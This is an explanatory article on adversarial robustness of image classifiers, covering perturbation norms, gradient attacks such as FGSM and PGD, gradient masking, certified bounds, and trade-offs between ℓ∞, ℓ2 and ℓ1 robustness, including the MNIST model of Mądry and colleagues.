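# Perturbation norms and local linearity in adversarial robustness

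## Norms, budgets and the loss around an input

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, because images are easy to alter slightly and a person can easily see that the subject is still the same. Researchers usually report robustness as the classifier's accuracy when an attacker may change each image by up to a set amount. This accuracy depends on how they measure the size of a change and on how well the attacker searches for changes that cause errors. The success of that search depends largely on the shape of the classifier's loss near each image.

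In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The direction of a change matters at least as much as its size, because random noise has far less effect. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

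### Measuring a change

An image with d pixel values is a vector x of d numbers, and a perturbation δ is another vector of the same length that the attacker adds to it. The ℓp norm of δ is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

Four versions are in common use. ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ (the limit as p grows) is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that change. It is still called a norm, although strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change leaves the count unchanged.

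Take an "image" of four pixels and two perturbations of it:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations are equal in ℓ2, but the evenly spread one is smaller in ℓ∞ and larger in ℓ0 and ℓ1. Neither mathematics nor human vision settles which is "really" smaller. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but declined to say which norm was best, because none matches perceived similarity perfectly. Conventions for measuring a single norm also differ slightly. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels in ℓ0, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel counts once, whereas counting coordinates would give three.

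### Budget, minimal distortion and robust accuracy

The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. The points within budget form a ball around the input x, and this ball is round for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞. The attacker wins if the classifier misclassifies any point in the ball that is a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images for which no such point exists.

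The same facts look different from the side of a single image. Its minimal adversarial distortion is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it; Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define it as the smallest distortion over all the adversarial examples of that input. If the model already gets the image wrong, the distortion is 0. An image withstands a budget of ε exactly when its minimal distortion is larger than ε, so robust accuracy is just a count over minimal distortions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it in this form:

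robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of test images with ‖δ*(x)‖p > ε,

where N is the number of test images and δ*(x) is the smallest successful perturbation of x.

Suppose five test images have minimal ℓ2 distortions of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With no attacker (ε = 0), the model classifies four of the five correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.2, 40% at ε = 0.5 and zero at ε = 1. The 40% figure alone does not show whether the two images still classified correctly at ε = 0.5 would be misclassified at 0.51 or only at 5, so some researchers plot robust accuracy against every budget, as a robustness curve.

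### Two balls that overlap

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3072. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 steps of an 8-bit colour value, or about 0.031) and 0.5 in ℓ2. These two numbers are on different scales, so the larger one is not necessarily the more generous budget.

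Neither the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 nor the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. A perturbation that moves every colour value by 8/255 sits at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, and its Euclidean length is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A perturbation within the ℓ2 budget can shift a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

Perfect robustness in one norm would guarantee only a little in the other. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the ℓ∞ cube has a radius of 8/255, so a model that withstood every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 would be guaranteed ℓ2 robustness only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5. Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3072 values changes each by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps out of 255, so a model that withstood every ℓ2 attack at 0.5 would be guaranteed ℓ∞ robustness only up to 0.009. Any robustness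 beyond these limits has to be measured. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model that resists dense changes, spread thinly over the whole image, may be much weaker against sparse ones.

### The loss as a function of the input

An attacker usually finds a damaging direction by using the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ denotes the model's weights, x the input image and y the correct label. The loss rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Training changes θ to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

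The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of x, with the weights fixed. It is easy to confuse with the better-known weight landscape, which is a single surface, averaged over the training set, with one dimension per weight. Each image has its own input landscape, with 3072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Flatness in one landscape does not by itself imply flatness in the other. For example, a network may tolerate small shifts in its weights and still have a loss that rises steeply a short distance from a given image.

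Near x, a Taylor expansion describes this surface. To first order,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

and to second order,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has 3072 entries, one for each colour value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. H is the Hessian, the 3072 × 3072 matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the input moves away from x. The curvature of the loss along a unit vector u is uᵀHu, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H are the maximum and minimum curvatures over all directions.

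If the Hessian is close to zero throughout the ball, the loss is locally linear, and the gradient at x accurately predicts how the loss changes anywhere in the ball. Large eigenvalues make the gradient change quickly in the corresponding directions, so the prediction holds only for short moves along them. The second-order term also grows with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. That square is about 3.0 at a corner of the usual ℓ∞ cube and at most 0.25 inside the usual ℓ2 ball, so the same curvature can produce an error in the linear approximation twelve times as large under the ℓ∞ budget.

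### From the gradient to an attack

If the first-order approximation were exact, the best attack would be the δ within budget that makes g·δ as large as possible. The answer differs from norm to norm. For a gradient of (3, −4) over two pixels:

| Norm | Best first-order step | Step for g = (3, −4) | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move every coordinate by ε, with the sign of its slope | (ε, −ε) | 7ε |
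| ℓ2 | move along the gradient, scaled to length ε | (0.6ε, −0.8ε) | 5ε |
| ℓ1 | spend the whole budget on the steepest coordinate | (0, −ε) | 4ε |

Under ℓ∞ the coordinates do not compete for the budget, so each goes to its limit. Under ℓ1 a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker puts it, and the steepest coordinate gives the best return. In general, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives from Hölder's inequality, the rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, ‖g‖q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. (The dual norm also gives the exact distance from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier.)

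The ℓ∞ step has a name of its own. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST to raise a maxout network's error rate to 89.4%.

FGSM relies entirely on the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the ℓ∞ form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

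xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current point, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ the projection simply clips each coordinate. For ℓ2 the attacker replaces the sign with the normalised gradient and shrinks any perturbation that has grown too long. ℓ1 is more awkward, since a step that touches one pixel at a time makes slow progress. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found PGD inefficient there and wrote a variant that moves all the coordinates whose slopes are above a chosen percentile, by equal amounts, before it projects.

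PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, which could be far below the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by restarting PGD from random points in the ℓ∞ ball, 100,000 times for each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart, with angles near 90° between them, but had almost the same loss. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They added that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods do not find.

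Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. The aim is to choose weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within each ball:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, engineers approximate the inner maximum with an attack. For each batch of images, they generate adversarial examples against the current weights, then update the weights on those examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, mixing clean and attacked images, and their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. The norm and budget chosen for training define one ball of perturbations, and the training objective does not cover the parts of other balls that lie outside it.

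### Gradient masking

All of these attacks need a useful gradient. If a defender rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the network's input unchanged. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays where it started. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who makes slightly larger changes will find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable.

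Researchers have mistaken weak attacks for evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded on 100% of images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

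When a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, the attack ran that step normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. When a defence randomised its input, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

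Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking:

- one-step attacks do better than many-step ones;
- attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these would be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack were working properly. Their absence is weaker evidence that it is working. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, since some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the listed signs. A more direct check is to run a gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs, though such attacks are slow and can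 fail for other reasons.

### Attacks give upper bounds

Szegedy and colleagues noted that computing the minimal distortion exactly is hard in general, and they used an approximation. Any distance found by an attack is an upper bound on the minimal distortion, so an adversarial example at distance 0.6 proves that the minimum is 0.6 or less. A failed attack gives no bound. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the example of five images, if a weak attack reaches the third image only at 0.7 when its true minimum is 0.3, the measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 60% instead of 40%. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image can only tighten these bounds.

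A lower bound on the perturbation needed for a successful attack requires a proof. Weng and colleagues derive one by dividing the lead of the top class's score over each rival's by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby. The smallest result over all rivals is a distance within which no attack can succeed. That rate is hard to determine for a large network, so their practical method estimates it from sampled gradients and loses the guarantee. Zhao notes that methods that keep the guarantee are often conservative and may fail to certify a model that is in fact robust.

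The gap between the measured distance and the true one can differ between norms. A model may seem to withstand ℓ2 changes better than ℓ∞ changes only because the ℓ2 attack was weaker. For example, Tramèr and Boneh report that training networks against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST leads to gradient masking against attacks in other norms.

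## A linear classifier, and data on which norms must conflict

For a linear classifier, the minimal adversarial distortion has an exact formula in every norm. The classifier has one weight per input coordinate and computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides between two labels. The gradient of the score is w at every point, so the first-order approximation is exact and the attacker has nothing to search for. If two norms disagree about such a model, the cause must lie in the norms and the weights, because weak attacks and gradient masking play no part.

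### The distance to a flat boundary

To change the label, the attacker needs a perturbation δ that brings the score to zero (and then a hair beyond), so w·δ must equal −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Since |w·δ| has to reach |f(x)|, it follows that

‖δ‖p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖q.

This is only a lower bound until someone produces a perturbation that attains it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use one whose i-th entry is

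δᵢ = −f(x) · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖q^q.

Multiplying each entry by wᵢ and adding up gives exactly −f(x), and the ℓp norm of δ comes to |f(x)| / ‖w‖q. The bound is therefore the distance itself. The perturbation is the best first-order step from the earlier table, with w as the gradient and just enough length to bring the score to zero. Its size in the three common norms is:

- |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞ (q = 1);
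- |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ under ℓ2 (q = 2);
- |f(x)| / ‖w‖∞ under ℓ1 (q = ∞).

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own such distance, equal to the predicted class's score minus the rival's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The minimal distortion is the smallest of these distances. The denominators change with the norm, so the nearest rival class can change too.

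The formula ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. That rule can only make an attack harder, so the formula gives a lower bound for real images.

### Two models that tie in ℓ2

This example compares two linear classifiers on an input with a score of f(x) = 1. The input is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3072, and both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1. The dense classifier has 3072 equal weights of 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. The sparse classifier has one weight of 1 and ignores the other 3071 coordinates.

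| Model | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖∞ | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 55.4 | 0.018 | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 1 | 55.4 |
| Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two models are equally robust in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the sparse model is 55 times as robust as the dense one, while in ℓ1 the dense model is more robust by the same factor. If every test image had a score of this size on the correct side, the dense model's robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would be 0% and the sparse model's 100%. At an ℓ1 budget of 10, the dense model would score 100% and the sparse model 0%. Both would score 100% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

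The dense model is fragile in ℓ∞ because 3072 changes, each too small to notice, all push the score the same way. Their combined effect is the basis of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that neural networks are too linear. In the sparse model, an ℓ∞ attacker has only one useful coordinate, which has to go all the way from black to white. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so an ℓ1 attacker does best to put the whole change into one coordinate. Because the sparse model has one large weight, a perturbation of a given ℓ1 size can move its score 55 times as far as the dense model's. The two models are equally robust in ℓ2 because a rotation of the coordinate system turns one weight vector into the other and preserves every ℓ2 distance.

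Hölder's inequality, applied to w and itself, gives ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖w‖∞. Dividing f(x)² by both sides turns this into a limit on the distances:

(ℓ∞ distance) × (ℓ1 distance) ≤ (ℓ2 distance)².

Both models in the table reach this limit exactly, as does any model with k equal non-zero weights. Such a model's distances are 1/√k in ℓ∞ and √k in ℓ1, or 0.1 and 10 when k = 100. At a fixed ℓ2 distance, increasing one of these distances can require reducing the other. Tramèr and Boneh credit Demontis and colleagues with showing this kind of trade-off between dual norms in linear classifiers.

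Few real weight vectors are this simple. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) analyses the case where w points in a random direction. For large d, its limits give ‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.80√d and ‖w‖∞ ≈ √(2 ln d / d). At d = 3072, the random model is nearly as fragile as the dense one in ℓ∞, with a distance of about 0.023, but much less robust in ℓ1, where its distance of roughly 14 is about a quarter of the dense model's.

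The weights also determine how much larger random noise must be than an attack to change the label. Franceschi and colleagues proved that random noise from an ℓp ball must exceed the minimal distortion by a factor of order d^(1/p) ‖w‖q / ‖w‖₂ to change the label with a given small probability. For ℓ∞, this factor is 55 for the dense model and 1 for the sparse one. Uniform noise on every coordinate flips the dense model's label in 1% of draws once its range reaches ±0.74, about 41 times what an attacker needs. For the sparse model, the range is ±1.02, and an attacker needs 1. The common observation that networks tolerate random noise far better than attacks therefore need not hold for every model in every norm.

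### When the boundary is curved

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so no single w fits the formula. The DeepFool attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore reapplies the formula at every step. It replaces the network near the current point with a linear approximation, moves the input to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, its perturbations averaged 0.2 of the image's ℓ2 length, against 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and it changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits ℓ∞ and not ℓ2. DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so its distances are upper bounds, like those of any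 other attack.

A lower bound needs the steepest gradient anywhere nearby. Let g be the lead of the predicted class's score over a rival's, and follow the straight line from x to x + δ. At each point on the line, Hölder's inequality limits the rate at which g can fall to ‖∇g‖q ‖δ‖p. If L is the largest value of ‖∇g‖q in the ℓp ball of radius R around x, then g cannot fall by more than L‖δ‖p inside that ball. The rival therefore cannot overtake as long as

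‖δ‖p < min( g(x) / L, R ).

L is called a local Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues use the smallest such distance over all rivals as their bound, and they extend it to networks with ReLU units, which have kinks where the ordinary gradient does not exist. For a linear classifier, the gradient is constant, so L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound equals the exact distance, provided R is large enough.

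Suppose the lead is 2, and ‖∇g‖q is 1 at the image but reaches 4 somewhere in a ball of radius 5 around it. The linear formula predicts a distance of 2, but the guaranteed distance is only 0.5. The true distance could be any value from 0.5 up, including more than 2. If the gradient norm never exceeded 1.1 in the ball, the guaranteed distance would be 1.8. Local linearity thus brings the provable distance close to the predicted one, but does not by itself make either of them large.

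To estimate L, Weng and colleagues sample 500 batches of 1,024 random points and record the largest gradient norm in each batch. They fit these maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima with a finite upper limit. They take the fitted limit as L and call the resulting distance the CLEVER score.

On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the average score in ℓ2 was 0.072, while the best attack needed a perturbation of 0.195. In ℓ∞ the figures were 0.002 and 0.018. The gap was proportionally wider in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2 for all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so the ℓ∞ figures locate the true distance less precisely. Perhaps the ℓ∞ attacks were further from optimal. Using a ball of radius R = 5 for both norms may also have contributed, since the ℓ∞ ball contains points much further from the image, where gradients may be steeper.

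An estimate of a lower bound can also be too high. On Inception-v3, a large network for classifying photographs, the ℓ2 score was not a lower bound for 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class, because the attack had found an adversarial example at a smaller distance. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gave a more drastic counterexample. Placing a staircase function (the pixel rounding already described as an example of gradient masking) in front of a vulnerable network makes all the sampled gradients zero. CLEVER's score then indicates that the network is extremely robust, although it is about as vulnerable as before.

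The theorem assumes a function without jumps, so a defender of CLEVER might call the staircase an unfair test. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with ramps, which satisfy the assumption and can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on one. The theorem still holds because the steep ramps make the true L huge, but random sampling will almost always miss this value.

A reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), points out that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which do not saturate as probabilities do, and that its many random samples are likely to escape a small masked region around the image. For layers without a usable gradient, such as the staircase, the reply combines CLEVER with the workaround Athalye and colleagues used to attack such defences. The workaround helps only an evaluator who knows the layer is there. Goodfellow had also objected that CLEVER gives no warning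 when masking makes its score unreliable.

### Data on which every classifier must fail

The dense and sparse models leave open the hope that some cleverer, non-linear classifier could do well in both ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data there is no such classifier. They borrowed a simple two-class distribution from Tsipras and colleagues:

- the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability;
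- one strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, x₁ to x_d, are independent Gaussians with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 3072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 0.977, two simple classifiers are equally accurate without an attacker:

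| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Under ℓ∞, budget 2η | Under ℓ1, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₀) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| sign(x₁ + … + x_d) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

The sparse model, sign(x₀), has one non-zero weight. An ℓ∞ change of 2η = 0.072 cannot turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can, by changing only that feature. The dense model sums the weak features with equal weights. The sum is typically 111, and an ℓ1 budget of 2 moves it by at most 2, but ℓ∞ changes of 0.072 to every weak feature can move it by 222.

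Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh states that the average of a classifier's error rates under these two attacks is at least 1/2, whatever the classifier. The proof needs only one perturbation from each ball:

r∞ = (0, −2yη, …, −2yη) and r₁ = (−2x₀, 0, …, 0).

The ℓ∞ norm of r∞ is 2η. The ℓ1 norm of r₁ is 2, because x₀ is always +1 or −1. Adding r∞ moves the mean of each weak feature from yη to −yη, so the weak features now have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Adding r₁ does the same to the strong feature. The four possible cases pair up:

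| True label | Perturbation | Strong feature distributed as in class | Weak features distributed as in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | r∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | r₁ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | r∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | r₁ | −1 | +1 |

In the top two rows the inputs have the same distribution, so any classifier outputs +1 with the same probability in both. Call it a. That output is correct in the top row and wrong in the row below it, which makes the accuracies a and 1 − a. In the bottom two rows, let b be the probability of the output +1. The accuracies there are 1 − b and b. The two labels are equally likely, so

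accuracy under r∞ = ½(a + 1 − b),

accuracy under r₁ = ½(1 − a + b).

These add up to 1 for any a and b, so the average accuracy against these two perturbations is 1/2. It cannot be higher against the worst perturbations in the two balls. Union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under both attacks, cannot exceed the average, so it is also at most 1/2. A classifier that always outputs +1 achieves 1/2 on both measures.

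Nothing in the argument depends on how anyone built or trained the classifier. It does depend on the budgets, which are just large enough to make each group of features imitate the other class. Tramèr and Boneh also show what happens with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3, for α = 2, p₀ ≈ 0.977 and at least 200 weak features. The classifier

sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d)(x₁ + … + x_d) )

then keeps its error against the union of the two attacks at or below 35%. Taking the sign of x₀ caps the strong feature's contribution at 3 in either direction, however far an ℓ1 attacker moves it. The rest of the ℓ1 budget has to go on weak features, where it achieves almost nothing. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features' contribution by 6, from a mean of 4 to a mean of −2, but the strong feature's 3 still tips the total the right way in most cases.

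An attacker who is allowed to mix the two norms defeats every classifier, including this one. Two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget is η, enough to reduce the mean of every weak feature to zero, and one-third of the ℓ1 budget is 1, enough to set x₀ to zero. The input then contains no information about the label. Mixing gives no such advantage against a linear classifier, because a blend of two perturbations changes the score by the same blend of their separate effects, which cannot exceed the larger one. The same reasoning applies to a network that is linear throughout both balls, and it implies that only a non-linear classifier could have achieved the 35%.

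### Concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, found a conflict between norms that involves no probabilities. One class lies on a sphere of radius r₁ and the other on a larger concentric sphere of radius r₂. They take the best boundary for a norm to be the set of points equally far, in that norm, from both classes. In ℓ2 this boundary is the sphere halfway between the two, and every data point is (r₂ − r₁)/2 away from it.

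For ℓ∞ they grow a cube outwards from the top of the inner sphere until its far corners touch the outer one. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both classes in ℓ∞, so it lies on the ℓ∞ boundary. Let Δ be half the cube's side. The inner sphere's top is (0, …, 0, r₁), and a far corner is (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ). The corner lies on the outer sphere when

(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

For fixed radii, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With r₁ = 1, r₂ = 3 and d = 3072, it is 0.050. The centre of the cube lies directly above the starting point, so an ℓ2 attacker also needs to travel only 0.050 to reach the boundary, compared with 1 for the ℓ2 boundary. In high dimensions the corners of a cube are far from its centre, so the cube meets the outer sphere while its centre is still close to the inner one.

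Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. This example does not establish that under their own measure of robustness, the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. Consider the two points on the diagonal whose coordinates are all 1/√d and all 3/√d. They differ by 0.036 in every coordinate, so any boundary that separates them must come within 0.018 of one of them in ℓ∞. The halfway sphere, which is the ℓ2 boundary, achieves 0.018 because its ℓ2 distance of 1 from the data guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of at least 1/√d. It is therefore optimal in ℓ∞ too on these spheres, whereas choosing the equidistant ℓ∞ boundary reduces the smallest ℓ2 distance by a factor of order √d.

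Training can still lead to the bad choice. Networks trained on such spheres with a loss designed for ℓ∞ robustness became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as the dimension rose.

### From invented data to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties of these distributions. The trade-offs in the models they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit that idea, but imperfect training could also cause them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say only that they expect the best ℓ2 and ℓ∞ boundaries to differ for most data.

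Theorem 1 relies on two attacks that make opposite classes identical in distribution, so no observer, human or machine, could tell them apart. The usual perturbation budgets for photographs don't do this, which is a good reason not to apply the theorem to images. People still recognise a dog after every colour value has moved by 8/255, or after an ℓ2 change of 0.5. As far as anyone can tell, human vision withstands both, but it is not known whether training can produce a network that does. Public models have not yet done so, and in the tests of *Auto-ART* (2026), models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. The sparse model has the same weakness, but proving that every classifier of photographs must have it would require budgets at which the classes overlap.

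## A digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST digit classifier that withstood almost every ℓ∞ attack they tried. Within a year, other researchers had fooled it with changes that were small in other norms. The team's own ℓ2 gradient attacks had missed most of these changes, and the network is small enough that the reason is visible in its weights.

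An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, nearly all of them black (0) or white (1). Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. When they trained it on clean images, its accuracy was 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. They then trained it on PGD examples, using 40 steps of size 0.01 inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. The resulting model's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

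A budget of 0.3 is large because it lets the attacker move every pixel almost a third of the way from black to white. At 0.5, the attacker could turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues also attacked the model with PGD in ℓ2, and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, where the altered digits might confuse a person. They published the model and invited others to attack it, provided they moved no pixel by more than 0.3.

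### Attacks in other norms

That condition struck Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, as unrealistic, so they dropped it. Their attack, EAD (for elastic-net attack to deep neural networks), looks for an image x′ that minimises

c·f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The term f falls as the wrong class overtakes the right one, until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The other two terms keep the change small in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Sharma and Chen computed the changes on three undefended networks and then showed the altered images to the adversarially trained one, counting on errors to transfer. With 1,000 test images and any wrong label counting as a success, they obtained these results:

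| Attack | Success rate | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

EAD changes a few pixels a lot, whereas PGD covers the image in noise. Sharma and Chen judged from sample pictures that the EAD images looked much less distorted. The experiment had no fixed budget in ℓ1 or ℓ2, so it does not give a robust accuracy in either norm. But it is in tension with the earlier ℓ2 result, because at margin 30 the attack fooled the model on nearly every image with an average ℓ2 size below 4.5.

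Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, set budgets in three norms and ran many attacks in each, keeping the best attack for each image. The table gives accuracy within the budget, with the median adversarial distance in brackets.

| Model | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9 pixels) |
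| Mądry and colleagues' model | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4 pixels) |
| Network with rounded inputs | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11 pixels) |

Adversarial training quadrupled the median distance in ℓ∞ and raised it slightly in ℓ2, but reduced it in ℓ0. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the model on half of the images, compared with nine for a network with no defence.

The last row of the table comes from a network that rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. An ℓ∞ change of 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of a pixel that starts at 0 or 1, so the attacker can only flip grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of strokes. This trivial step, without any adversarial training, matched the model's median ℓ∞ distance. Much of the robustness at 0.3 can therefore be achieved just because MNIST images are almost black and white.

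The ℓ2 result depended heavily on the attack. At a budget of 1.5, the model kept 88% accuracy against iterated gradient steps in ℓ2 but only 37% against the Boundary Attack. The median distance to an adversarial example was 4.8 with the gradient steps and 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking at each step that the model still misclassifies it. Mądry and colleagues had found a median ℓ2 distance above 5, which Schott and colleagues attribute to the lack of such an attack.

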